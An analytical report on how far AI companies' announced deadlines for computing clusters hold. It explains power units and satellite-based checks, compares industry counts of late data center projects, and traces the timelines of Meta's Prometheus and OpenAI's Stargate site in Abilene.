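# How reliable are company deadlines for AI computing clusters?

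## What a compute deadline promises, and how outsiders check it

An AI computing cluster is a large group of specialized chips wired together to work on one job, along with the buildings, power supply and cooling that keep them running. AI companies use clusters to train new models and to run finished ones for customers. The largest need more electricity than a big city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the biggest at about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of computing power capacity in November 2026, while San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks such sites through satellite images and public records. A site of that size costs tens of billions of dollars and usually takes more than a year to build. Companies tend to name a date for it early, and investors, customers and rivals plan around it.

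In a July 2025 post on the social network Threads introducing Prometheus, a cluster in Ohio, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "it's coming online in '26", according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Will Build Gigawatt-Size Data Centers* (2025). Two weeks later, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he repeated the year and added that Meta thought Prometheus would be "the world's first 1GW+ cluster", a gigawatt (GW) being 1,000 MW. Neither statement specifies how much of Prometheus had to be running for it to count as online, such as whether one building would be enough, or whether the gigawatt refers to the power of the chips or of the whole site. It's also unclear whether the 2026 date applies to the full gigawatt, because on the call Zuckerberg simply joined the two claims with "and".

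### The stages of a build

A company's deadline can refer to any of several steps between announcing a cluster and having it fully working. The developer first secures land and applies for permits. Construction starts with clearing the land and continues through foundations, walls and roofs. The builder then hands the building over to the AI company or to a cloud company that will rent out the chips inside. The site also needs electricity, from the grid or from on-site generators, and crews install the chips and the network that connects them. First use comes when some of the chips start doing work. Full capacity, the size given in the headline, comes last, sometimes years later.

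Handover is the stage most easily mistaken for completion. Bacudo (2026), in *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease*, reported that the developer Giga Energy expects a 60 MW site in Texas to be "ready for service" in spring 2027. That is the landlord's date for the facility, not the date when the tenant, an unnamed AI cloud company, will have chips running there. The word "delivered" is also ambiguous, since a supplier may use it for a bare building or for a hall full of installed chips.

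"Operational" should mean that chips are in place, powered, cooled and available for work, but Epoch AI notes that some companies count from the day a site starts drawing power and others from the day the computing clusters first come online. The first two buildings of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, have two start dates for a similar reason. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research*, a newsletter from a firm that sells monitoring data, gives 30 September 2025, citing the developer, Crusoe, and 31 July 2025, citing a market-research firm. The buildings would have met a 31 August deadline by the July date and missed it by the September date.

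Prometheus was also on time under one reading of its deadline and late under another. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, a dated record of the site, shows the first buildings running by autumn 2025, before the 2026 date Zuckerberg had given. In *Inside Prometheus*, Meta's engineering account, Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) wrote that the first phase was complete and had trained the company's Muse models. But they also wrote that Meta was still working toward about a million chips. Epoch estimated 471 MW of power for computing at the end of August 2026 and projected 1,022 MW only for the third quarter of 2028. If the promise was a full gigawatt of computing power in 2026, the projected delay is about a year and a half.

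### Megawatts, gigawatts and H100-equivalents

Some of that delay depends on whether power is measured as IT power or facility power. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone (chips, network and storage). Facility power covers the whole site, including cooling and lighting. Epoch AI converts between them using a ratio it calls peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), which is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power. The default ratio is 1.2 for hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon that build their own data centers, and 1.4 for everyone else.

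Epoch measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a compact number format common in AI training. Epoch divides the number of 8-bit operations a site could perform per second by that figure.

A sample record in the documentation of Epoch AI's database, dated March 2026, shows the three units side by side:

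- IT power: 206 MW
- Facility power: 206 MW × 1.4 = 288 MW
- Computing capacity: 5.04 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ = 254,674 H100-equivalents

At that rate, a gigawatt of IT power supports about 1.24 million H100-equivalents. A gigawatt of facility power leaves 714 MW for the computers, enough for about 880,000. If a company promises "1 GW" without saying which kind of power it means, the promised capacity could differ by roughly 350,000 H100-equivalents.

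*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), which compiled a dataset of 825 systems, found no standard in the power figures that owners reported. Some may cover only the computing load, and others the entire site. Chip counts can also be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, so a reader who doesn't know which of them an announcement counts can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

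Prometheus reaches 1 GW of facility power a year or more before it reaches 1 GW of IT power. Epoch's projections put the site past 1 GW of IT power in mid-2028. Multiplying them by Epoch's default ratios of facility power to IT power gives a date for facility power of January 2027 (at 1.4) or July 2027 (at 1.2). The right ratio for Prometheus is uncertain because Meta has spread the cluster over its own buildings, rented ones and weatherproof tents.

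### Who stands behind the date

How much weight a date deserves also depends on where it appeared and who gave it. Formal statements include guidance, which is a forecast that a listed company gives investors, usually with its quarterly results. They also include the registration statement, or S-1, which a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public.

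| Statement | Who makes it | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Social media post | Usually a chief executive | Mostly reputation, plus the general law against misleading investors |
| Press release | The company, often jointly with suppliers or customers | Much the same, and each partner may answer only for its own part |
| Interview | An executive of any company involved | Very little, since plans and hopes sound alike |
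| Guidance | The management of a listed company | Investors, who compare it with the next quarter's results |
| S-1 | The company, its directors and the banks selling the shares | Share buyers, who can sue over false statements |
| Building or air permit | The developer or site owner, often through a subsidiary | Officials, who can penalize false information or unpermitted work |

The formal documents bind people mainly to facts about the present. Meta opened its July 2025 call with the usual warning that results may "differ materially" from its executives' forecasts, and that it had no obligation to update those forecasts. US law gives forecasts with such warnings a good deal of protection. Permit officials likewise care about what a developer builds and emits, and much less about whether it finishes on time. According to Voltgrid News' *Galaxy Digital Registers $1.3B, 349,594 sq ft Helios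 5 Building in Texas* (2026), a subsidiary of the developer Galaxy Digital registered a new building with a completion date of June 2028. That date is only a plan, but it is useful because it refers to one identifiable building.

### Checking from outside

Outsiders can check these dates because AI chips produce a lot of heat. A rack of ordinary servers commonly uses about 10 kilowatts, while a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips uses more than 100, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Removing that much heat requires large outdoor chillers or cooling towers, which satellites can photograph. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites arrive about every three days, clouds permitting, and are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a chiller requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters per pixel.

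The fans matter because cooling capacity tracks their number and size. Epoch AI worked out the relationship from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and estimates a site's power in two steps:

IT power = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The overhead term accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, in addition to heat from the computers. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and its model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the site listed a water flow that converts to about 212 MW.

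Most estimates are rougher than that. Epoch estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Prometheus in August 2026, that means a range of about 336 to 659 MW around the estimate of 471 MW. The real error is probably larger, because Epoch tuned the model on some of the same reference cases it uses to report the error. The estimates also depend on identifying equipment correctly. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Outsiders can therefore use images to detect a missing building or a site at half its claimed power, but not to determine whether a company fell 10% short.

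Air-quality permits narrow the range of power estimates by listing the backup generators, which developers often size to carry the whole site, though this is becoming less common at the largest sites. If someone discloses the number and type of chips, Epoch can multiply the chip count by the power each chip needs, a method it trusts more than estimating from the cooling. Epoch's six sources for Abilene gave figures from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and it settled on 147 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying on permits and company publications alone.

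None of this shows whether a finished-looking building contains chips, or whether they are running. Heat is the best clue. In May 2026 a row of Meta's tents at Prometheus looked structurally complete, but construction was continuing around them. Infrared drone video from 31 August showed bright roof vents on four of the six tents, and showed that turbines making up 69% of the neighboring gas plant's capacity were running. Four of six tents is 67%, so the two figures match closely.

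Warm heat exchangers at Abilene show that equipment inside is using power. SynMax calls them "definitive evidence" of live AI work on a particular Nvidia chip, which is too strong because a thermal image can't identify the chip or the customer. SynMax itself also expects later buildings to give off some heat during testing, before any handover. Capacity isn't a measure of actual use either, since Epoch AI estimates that average consumption at these sites is typically 60–80% of capacity.

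Start dates are even less certain. Where Epoch AI has no direct sign that a building is operating, it assumes that the building starts up 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Pilz and colleagues could not reliably determine when systems first ran, so in most cases they used the date when someone first reported that the system existed. That date can make a punctual cluster look late, because some owners wait months after switching on to announce it. It can also hide a delay, because other owners announce a system before anyone can use it.

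Outsiders' forecasts slip as well. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that Prometheus would pass 1 GW of facility power in May 2026. According to Epoch's later figures, the site was still far below 1 GW at the end of August.

### Scoring a date

A fair score measures the slip, which is the time between the announced date and the actual date. The announced date is the first one the company gave in public for a cluster or a stated part of it, even if the company later revised it. The actual date must be for the same milestone and the same quantity, in the same unit. A builder's handover date, for example, doesn't show when chips start work. If a company names only a year, the deadline is 31 December. If the actual date is estimated from a building's roof and an assumed interval of 150 days, a slip of a few weeks is too small to show that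 the company was late.

By this rule Meta met its date for Prometheus coming online. The gigawatt gets no score, because Zuckerberg never clearly gave it a year.

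## Counts of late projects, and the dispute over what to count

Prometheus is only one site, and measuring how often dates hold in general requires following many projects. Several research firms now do this, and most put the share of late projects between a quarter and a half. But they count different projects and define "late" differently, and most of their figures are forecasts rather than results.

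### A list fixed in advance

The best way to measure lateness is a cohort count, in which an analyst fixes a list of projects and their due dates, then later checks how many were finished on time. Fixing the list matters because developers keep revising their dates. If a database stores only the latest date for each project, a data center that missed a December 2025 deadline is listed as due in 2026, with no record of the delay.

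SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* appears to be the only public cohort count of data centers. SynMax went back to its database from 8 September 2025 and took all 168 projects due online by 30 June 2026, which had a combined capacity of 11 GW. The due dates came from IIR, a market-research firm that works with SynMax.

About half of the capacity on the list, 5.5 GW, arrived on time. Projects that entered the database only after September added another 5.3 GW, so about 10 GW came online across the whole market by June. The list therefore overestimated the total by only about 10%, even though half the capacity it listed was at sites that did not open on time.

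Large data centers take so long to build that much of that 5.3 GW was probably under construction in September 2025 but missing from the database. The 50% figure therefore applies only to projects with a date on record. Nobody can say whether the unlisted projects were late, because the database had no planned dates for them.

SynMax also checked whether it could have spotted the late projects in advance. Its satellite images show when crews cleared the land and put up the first structures. SynMax used those dates, and the time earlier projects took to finish, to calculate an earliest, median and latest completion date for each project. It then compared these with the dates in IIR's records.

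| Reported date, compared with SynMax's forecast | Projects | Capacity | Projects that slipped | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the earliest date | 12 | 2.2 GW | 11 | 282 days |
| Between the earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 GW | 31 | 106 days |
| Before the median date | 100 | 7.5 GW | 66 | 192 days |

The 12 projects in the top row would have needed to go up faster than SynMax's quickest past builds to meet their reported dates. Eleven missed, and the exception was a 30 MW facility. The average shift of 282 days is probably mostly the distance to new target dates, which may move again. Only 295 days separate 8 September from 30 June, so the projects could already be 282 days late on average only if nearly all of them were due in the first few weeks of that period.

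The bottom row is harder to interpret. SynMax writes that accuracy at the median date is "near 50%", but its table gives 66% of projects and 69% of capacity. The top two rows also add up to 51 projects, not 100. SynMax labels each row "within 90 days", so the bottom row may include projects due up to 90 days after the median date, which might explain both discrepancies. Subtracting those 51 projects from 100 would leave 49 close to the median, of which 24 slipped, or 49%. SynMax doesn't confirm this, and the same subtraction by capacity gives only about 20%.

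Even so, the images separated good dates from bad ones fairly well. The 68 projects outside the bottom row totaled about 3.5 GW. If 5.5 GW of the whole list was late, only about 0.3 GW of that can have come from those 68. In September 2025, an outsider with these forecasts could have identified the group with nearly all of the late capacity, but would also have doubted 34 projects that were not late.

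There are several reasons to treat the count with caution. SynMax sells these forecasts and published the exercise as evidence that they work. It had posted the result by 19 June 2026, before the last due dates passed, so a few projects may have arrived after the count. The totals also don't quite agree, because 5.5 GW from the list and 5.3 GW from elsewhere make 10.8 GW, while the market total is given as 10 GW. If 10 GW is right, only 4.7 GW of the list, or 43%, arrived on time.

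SynMax's forecasts are also for completed construction, which it treats as close to the start of operations. This assumption is generous for an AI cluster, because crews may still have to install and connect the chips. The start dates that SynMax used as a check are usually precise only to the quarter, and they may be too early. SynMax gives two start dates for Abilene, and the one from IIR is two months earlier than the developer's. If IIR's dates are often early, the true on-time share is below half.

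Finally, the count uses dates from a database. SynMax says such dates usually come from permits, press releases and insider estimates, but it doesn't say how many of the 168 came from a company's public statement. Some of the sites may not be for AI, because the database includes cryptocurrency mines. In SynMax's *Beyond the Hype*, written at about the time of the September list, however, mines made up only 0.5 GW of the 8 GW that SynMax then expected to be late.

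### What happened to the projects due in 2025

Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, published the best-known figure for a full calendar year. According to its February 2026 report, as quoted in OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026), developers had planned to open 110 data centers in 2025, but 26% were late and developers "quietly" pushed back the operating dates of another 10%.

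Sightline's publications differ on whether the 26% refers to projects or capacity. The report applies it to the 110 projects. In the firm's web summary, *Data center outlook*, Wang (2026) wrote that 26% of "expected capacity" slipped, and Sightline Climate (2026) used similar wording in a press release. The difference could be large, since one late gigawatt campus has as much capacity as 20 late sites of 50 MW.

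The 26% is almost certainly a share of projects. The report gives the percentage together with the number it was calculated from. The version that calls it a share of capacity continues with "another 10% of projects", which makes sense as an addition only if the 26% also refers to projects. Latitude Media (2026), which interviewed Olivia Wang, a co-author of the report, and Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) both gave the figure as 26% of 110 projects. About 29 projects were therefore late, and about 11 more had quietly changed dates. Measured from the first announced date, about 40 of the 110 projects slipped, or 36%.

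This design is weaker than SynMax's because Sightline says it updates its database continuously and gives no date on which it fixed the list of 110 projects. The database covers projects above 50 MW announced since January 2024. If the 110 come from that database, each had a promised schedule of less than two years, which biases the list toward ambitious dates.

The count also leaves out some of the companies that matter most for AI. Wang told Latitude Media that Amazon, Meta, the developer Vantage and the Stargate project don't share their timelines. The developer QTS publishes its timelines on its website, and about a quarter of its pipeline of nearly 5 GW was still under construction despite commitments to finish by the end of 2025. A count like this can include QTS's missed deadlines, but not delays at companies that don't publish their timelines.

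Despite late projects, nearly 6 GW came online in 2025, a record, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Wang also said delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer developers. This suggests that 36% is too high for an experienced builder, though Sightline didn't publish separate rates for the two groups.

### Forecasts for 2026

Sightline expected 30–50% of the capacity planned for 2026 to miss the end of the year. Developers worldwide had scheduled at least 16 GW across about 140 projects, but by February only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress. Builds typically take 12 to 18 months. If that held for every project, all 11 GW would be late, or 69% of the total. Sightline's lower estimate allows for some very fast construction, or for work that its researchers hadn't detected.

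The estimate changed as it spread. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, reported a share of capacity as a share of projects. TechSpot (2026) applied the global range to the United States alone and wrote that the data centers would be "delayed or canceled", although Sightline had counted only nine cancellations in its database. In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, attributed the same numbers to a firm called Currence, which is Sightline's new name. Its founders had announced the change in June in Zou and Taylor's *The IPO boom is back, baby!*. A reader who saw the numbers under both names could easily have mistaken the second report for independent confirmation.

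The Financial Times published a separate estimate in April 2026, using SynMax's satellite data. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) reports that about 40% of US sites due in 2026 looked likely to miss their dates by more than three months, and that OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy denied this about their own projects. The estimate was a forecast based on construction progress, eight months before the end of the year. The April coverage doesn't give the number of sites behind the percentage.

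SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* shows with a few examples how the firm reaches such a judgment. At a site labeled DC01, due on 30 June 2026, crews cleared land in September 2025 and put up the first structures in March 2026. The shell was still unfinished in late April, and SynMax's median estimate was 20 April 2027, almost ten months after the due date. Another site, CLT04, had the same due date but only cleared ground, and SynMax expected it in December 2027. The method can also show that a project is ahead of schedule, as with one building due at the end of 2027 that had a median estimate of May 2027.

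SynMax adds that companies often replace an early date with a later one, and that it now records both. It doesn't say which it used for the 40% figure. A project whose target had already moved from 2025 to mid-2026 would look on time by the current date but very late by the original.

In the same month, Oxford University's Smith School and Marex, a financial services group, put the share of planned AI data centres behind schedule at 35–50%. The announcement of their white paper, *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (Oxford Smith School, 2026), does not give the number of projects or define "behind schedule". It also refers to capacity that developers have "inflated or postponed", so the range may cover more than missed dates. Marex funded the research and works in the commodity markets that the paper analyzes. On this evidence, the range adds little to the other estimates.

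### Proposals that may never be built

Some of the gloomiest figures measure projects' progress against their original proposals, not against deadlines. Uptime Institute, which certifies and studies data centers, tracks publicly announced projects of more than 100 MW this way. In its *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), 51% of the proposals from 2021 to 2024 were uncertain, delayed, stalled or canceled.

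The "troubled" label combines very different outcomes. Of the 250 proposals in its sample for those years, Uptime classed 48% (about 120) as uncertain, delayed or stalled, and only 3% (about eight) as canceled. In the other half, 12% of all proposals had a first phase running and 37% didn't yet. A late campus and one with no buyer both count as troubled, while a campus in planning counts as healthy even if its first target date has passed.

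Uptime also expects only 25% of planned power to come into use. It assumes that half of the proposed projects will be built and that half of those will reach their projected power. That gives 25% only if the built projects that fall short contribute nothing. If they averaged half of their planned power, and all projects were the same size, the total would be 37.5%. Either way, the estimate is a judgment about how much power will eventually come into use, and it doesn't include a deadline.

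Two analysts at GlobalData, a business data company, reported in MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) that 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025, or 90%, had not reached construction by June 2026. GlobalData rated only 31 of the 526 as highly likely to reach construction. But the same article puts the time to permit, power and build an AI data center at two to three years or more, so a project announced in late 2025 and still in planning the following June could be on schedule. The 149 projects from 2023 that haven't started construction are better evidence of trouble, though the article gives no total for that year.

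In the US Federal Reserve staff paper *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) used construction records from 2003 to 2025 and found that developers abandoned about 33% of US data center plans. Plans typically took about a year to reach construction, and developers abandoned only a small share after that point. Currence's founders are more pessimistic about current plans, writing that roughly half of the capacity announced in the US will never be built. Fortune (2026) reported that only a third of projects in a 241 GW pipeline were under active development at the end of 2025.

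These rates bear on whether a project will exist and shouldn't be read as rates of lateness. Citing Uptime's 51% in an argument about missed deadlines mixes projects that arrived six months late with projects that never had land, power or customers.

### SemiAnalysis's objection

The sharpest criticism of these counts came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data center forecasts. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) accept that delays happen and describe several they tracked themselves, including at sites for Nebius, CoreWeave and Oracle. They argue that the widely quoted share uses the wrong list of projects for its denominator.

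SemiAnalysis objects partly to the coverage of Sightline's data. An April article by Bloomberg used that data to report that 12 GW was due in the US in 2026, with about 5 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis's satellite analysis put the two largest hyperscalers alone above 5 GW, counting only the data centers they were building for themselves. SemiAnalysis argues that Sightline's list mostly contains large, publicly announced projects, and so overrepresents inexperienced developers with speculative plans.

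Most of the supposedly late capacity never had a realistic 2026 date. Data City, a planned 5 GW campus in Texas, was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026, but SemiAnalysis found no physical progress in satellite images and no news since the announcement. APR Energy announced that the first phase of a 400 MW campus was "slated for early 2026" while it was still looking for a developer and customers. The company behind Cloudburst, also in Texas, had promised 50 MW in 2026 out of an eventual 1.2 GW, but some public trackers recorded the full 1.2 GW as due that year, 24 times the promised amount.

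SemiAnalysis keeps projects like these out of its near-term forecast and places them in 2028 or later. It points out that over the six months to June 2026, its estimate for the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% for data centers that North American hyperscalers build for themselves, and by less than 5% for colocation sites, which a landlord builds and leases out.

The criticism of coverage is convincing. SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* (2026) forecasts about as much new capacity in the US alone as Sightline lists for the whole world. According to WireByte's *US Datacenter Capacity Delays Raise Concerns* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies counted 24 GW of US capacity planned for 2026, of which 12 GW was under construction in June. Four months of building explains some of the difference from Sightline's 5 GW, but probably not most of it. Speculative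 projects also get into these lists, such as Data City, one of the seven largest campuses in Uptime's sample.

The stability of SemiAnalysis's own forecast is much weaker evidence. A forecast that hasn't changed may still be wrong. This one also leaves out dates that SemiAnalysis considers unrealistic, so its stability means that few delays surprised the firm, not that few companies missed their announced dates. And because the forecast is a total, a late site and an unexpected new one can cancel each other out.

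### Testing the objection against the cohort

SynMax's cohort count is a useful test because giant speculative campuses don't dominate its list. The average project was about 65 MW, and every project was due within ten months. If the unrealistic dates cited in the objection explain most of the lateness, most of it should disappear when those dates are excluded.

The 12 projects with dates earlier than SynMax's earliest estimate are the obvious ones to remove, since anyone with satellite images could have rejected them in September 2025. That leaves 156 projects with about 8.8 GW, of which roughly 3.3 GW was late:

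- Full list: 5.5 ÷ 11 = 50% of capacity late
- Without the 12 impossible dates: 3.3 ÷ 8.8 = about 38% late

Unrealistic dates therefore account for a good part of the problem, but a large part remains. SemiAnalysis would probably remove more projects, because it looks for at least two of secured land, a defined power source and approved permits. SynMax hasn't published enough detail about the cohort to apply that test. A stricter filter could lower the 38% further, but the result would show how often dates hold for projects an expert already believes in, rather than how often announced dates hold overall.

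The cohort also shows how SemiAnalysis's total could be nearly right while many individual dates were wrong. By June 2026 the market had added about 10 GW against a listed 11 GW, even though half of the listed capacity was late, because unlisted projects made up the difference. SemiAnalysis tracks more than 5,000 facilities and may well have known about many of those projects, in which case its forecast of the total would have held up even if companies were no more punctual.

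SynMax has since moved partway toward SemiAnalysis's position. In July it wrote that projects already under construction were "advancing on schedule" and that the real bottleneck was getting to the start of land clearing. The Federal Reserve data fit the idea that most failures come early, at least for abandoned projects. A project is far more likely to be built once construction starts, but SynMax's claim about schedules is too strong. DC01 had walls going up in April and was still almost ten months behind by SynMax's own estimate.

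### How 2026 is turning out

As of early December 2026, there is no full count for the year yet. The two forecasts to check in January are SynMax's 14–16 GW of new US capacity and SemiAnalysis's 21 GW, which IIR's database also pointed to. SynMax's forecast is lower because developers hadn't cleared land for about 2 GW of the 21 GW by July, and several more gigawatts would have to finish before their median completion dates.

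If SynMax is right, 24–33% of the expected capacity won't arrive in 2026. SynMax wrote that 21 GW would be possible only if its list was missing projects, and that it saw no evidence of this. But in its own cohort count, about half of the capacity that came online had been missing from the list nine months earlier. The list had more than doubled in size by then, so it probably omits less capacity, but the cohort result is a reason to expect some omissions.

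SynMax's forecast for the year has also become slightly more pessimistic. In January, its *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* put the 2026 target at 22.6 GW and expected a shortfall of at least 4 GW, which implied at most 18.6 GW. In its July note, SynMax describes 14–16 GW as the same forecast it had made since January, but that whole range is below the earlier maximum.

The latest physical check, SynMax's *Placing the Bust*, found that only 10% of the US capacity due in 2026 showed no activity on the ground in data from 14 August. That is far better than Sightline's February figure, which showed no construction progress for about 69% of the capacity on its global list. But the checks were six months apart and covered different lists, and SynMax's test is easy to pass because cleared land counts as activity. A site that is only cleared land in August is very unlikely to have a working cluster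 by December.

Of the capacity planned for 2027, 39%, or roughly 14 GW, had no cleared land, down from 79% in SynMax's January estimate. Developers may have started work on many of the sites that were uncleared in January or moved some of them to later years, but SynMax doesn't separate the two.

Changed dates will also complicate the final count for 2026. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) reports that by June, publicly traded companies had deferred about 4.5 GW to late 2027. Any of those projects originally due in 2026 will be missing from a list of that year's projects drawn up in December, so a count based on that list will understate the delays. A fair count needs the list as it stood in January.

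Citing the Financial Times, the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, reported in October that at least 47 large US projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused approval during the year. Without the total number of projects, this count can't be converted into a rate. The count would also rise even if the rate stayed the same, because new proposals keep arriving. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals above 100 MW in the first half of 2026.

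### Whose dates the counts use

No public study measures how often companies meet the deadlines their executives announce. The counts of late projects use dates from commercial databases, which may draw on a chief executive's promise, a contractor's schedule or a permit, so none of the counts supports a claim such as "Meta meets 60% of its dates".

Two firms come close in products they sell to clients. For its June analysis, SynMax compared construction progress with the date in a company's earnings guidance, or with IIR's date. It called Microsoft's schedule the most aggressive compared with conditions on the ground and described Google as conservative, but only subscribers can see the table of companies and projects. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* compares promised with delivered megawatts every quarter for every hyperscaler and neocloud (a newer company that mainly rents out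 AI chips). The scores aren't public, and the product description doesn't define "promised", which matters because a company that keeps revising its promises would score very differently on its first date than on its latest.

In the table below, only the top two rows measure projects against dates that had already passed or were about to.

| Source | Denominator | Definition of "late" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
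| SynMax, cohort count | 168 projects (11 GW) listed in September 2025 as due by June 2026 | Not online by the date in IIR's database | About 50% of capacity late |
| Sightline Climate, 2025 | 110 projects due in 2025 | Delayed, or operating date moved back | 26% of projects delayed, a further 10% moved |
| Sightline Climate, 2026 | About 140 projects (16 GW) worldwide | Not online by the end of 2026 | 30–50% of capacity (forecast) |
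| Financial Times and SynMax | US sites due in 2026 | More than three months behind | About 40% of sites (forecast) |
| SynMax, July 2026 | 21 GW expected in the US in 2026 | Not operational by the end of 2026 | 24–33% of capacity (forecast) |
| Oxford Smith School and Marex | Planned AI data centers, number not given | "Behind schedule", not defined | 35–50% |
| Uptime Institute, status | 250 proposals above 100 MW from 2021–24 | Uncertain, delayed, stalled or canceled, with no fixed date | 51% of proposals |
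| Uptime Institute, power | Planned power of proposals since 2021 | Never comes into use | 75% of power, leaving 25% (forecast) |
| GlobalData, in MEED | 583 projects announced in 2025 | Not yet under construction, whatever the due date | 90% of projects |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | SemiAnalysis's own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 | Change in the forecast over six months | About 1% for hyperscalers' own sites, under 5% for leased sites |

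## Timelines of the largest sites

Those counts don't match companies' public deadlines to the specific buildings they were about. Outsiders can do this for the largest sites, because satellites photograph them often and the developer, the chip owner and the tenant all make statements about the same buildings. The fullest record is for OpenAI's flagship site in Abilene, Texas. The site is part of Stargate, a $500 billion program that OpenAI runs with the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Crusoe builds the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

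### Abilene, building by building

Crusoe gave the first dates in October 2024, when it planned only two buildings with 206 MW (Crusoe, 2024). It said that an unnamed tenant would start moving in during the first half of 2025 and that it would deliver the full capacity within that year. In March 2025, Crusoe announced six more buildings, bringing the total to eight buildings and 1.2 GW, and expected to complete them in mid-2026 (Crusoe, 2025). This appears to be the first public date for the whole campus. Crusoe also said then that the first two buildings would be "energized", or connected to power, in the first half of 2025.

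In a May release about financing, Crusoe (2025) repeated both dates but changed the mid-2026 target for the six new buildings from completion to energization. That target is easier to meet, since a building can have electricity months before it has working chips. The date had not changed by November 2025, when Crusoe topped out the last building, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. In March 2026, three months before the deadline, Crusoe (2026) gave a new date, "by the end of 2026", and didn't mention the old one.

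Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a dated log of the site, shows when the buildings actually started work.

| Building | First announced date | Operational, according to Epoch AI | Total IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First half of 2025 (energized) | About 26 September 2025 | 103 MW |
| 2 | First half of 2025 (energized) | About 24 December 2025 | 206 MW |
| 3 and 4 | Mid-2026 (completed) | About 23 May 2026 | 412 MW |
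| 5 and 6 | Mid-2026 (completed) | By 10 September 2026 | 618 MW |
| 7 and 8 | Mid-2026 (completed) | About 1 November 2026 (estimate) | 824 MW |

Some of these dates are better supported than others. For Building 1, Epoch had a satellite image from 26 September showing a finished building with neatly parked cars, and an announcement four days later in which Crusoe (2025) called the first phase "up and running". Building 2 still had trucks and construction equipment around it in that image. Its December date comes from a state filing that gave the expected completion date for its data halls, and an image from mid-January is consistent with it. The date for Buildings 5 and 6 is the day Oracle told investors it had delivered them, so they may have been ready some weeks earlier.

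The first phase was on time if the milestone is energizing the buildings, as Crusoe specified. Crusoe wrote in September 2025 that it had energized both buildings within a year of starting construction in June 2024, and Oracle began delivering racks of chips in June 2025. Crusoe also promised to deliver the full 200 MW within 2025. By Epoch's dates, it did so with a week to spare, but that margin is well within the uncertainty. If "energized" is taken to mean "operational", Building 1 was 88 days late and Building 2 was 177 days late.

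The whole campus slipped by about four months, from 30 June to an estimated 1 November 2026. That is 124 days beyond the 469 that Crusoe allowed when it announced the second phase, an overrun of about 26%. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings on its September call, so the November date is Epoch's estimate from comparing images. Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September, and Epoch assumed that Building 3 needed seven more months, until April. But Epoch now lists Building 3 as starting in late May. With that date, the same method gives about 18 November for Building 8, a slip of 141 days.

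The March 2025 target was for completion, and Crusoe clearly missed it. On 9 June 2026, Crusoe (2026) described six of the eight buildings as still under construction, and in late July Epoch found that crews were still fitting out Buildings 5 to 8. Crusoe's May wording could be read as promising only power, which a building under construction may well have.

The delay to Buildings 3 and 4 is harder to establish. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects and data centers, counts them as behind schedule in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* because their building permits gave March 2026 as the finish date and they weren't online in June. But a building permit covers construction, and both buildings looked complete from above on 24 March. Crusoe may have finished construction roughly on time and spent the next two months or more installing and testing equipment.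 The delay is about two months only if the permit date is treated as the deadline for working chips.

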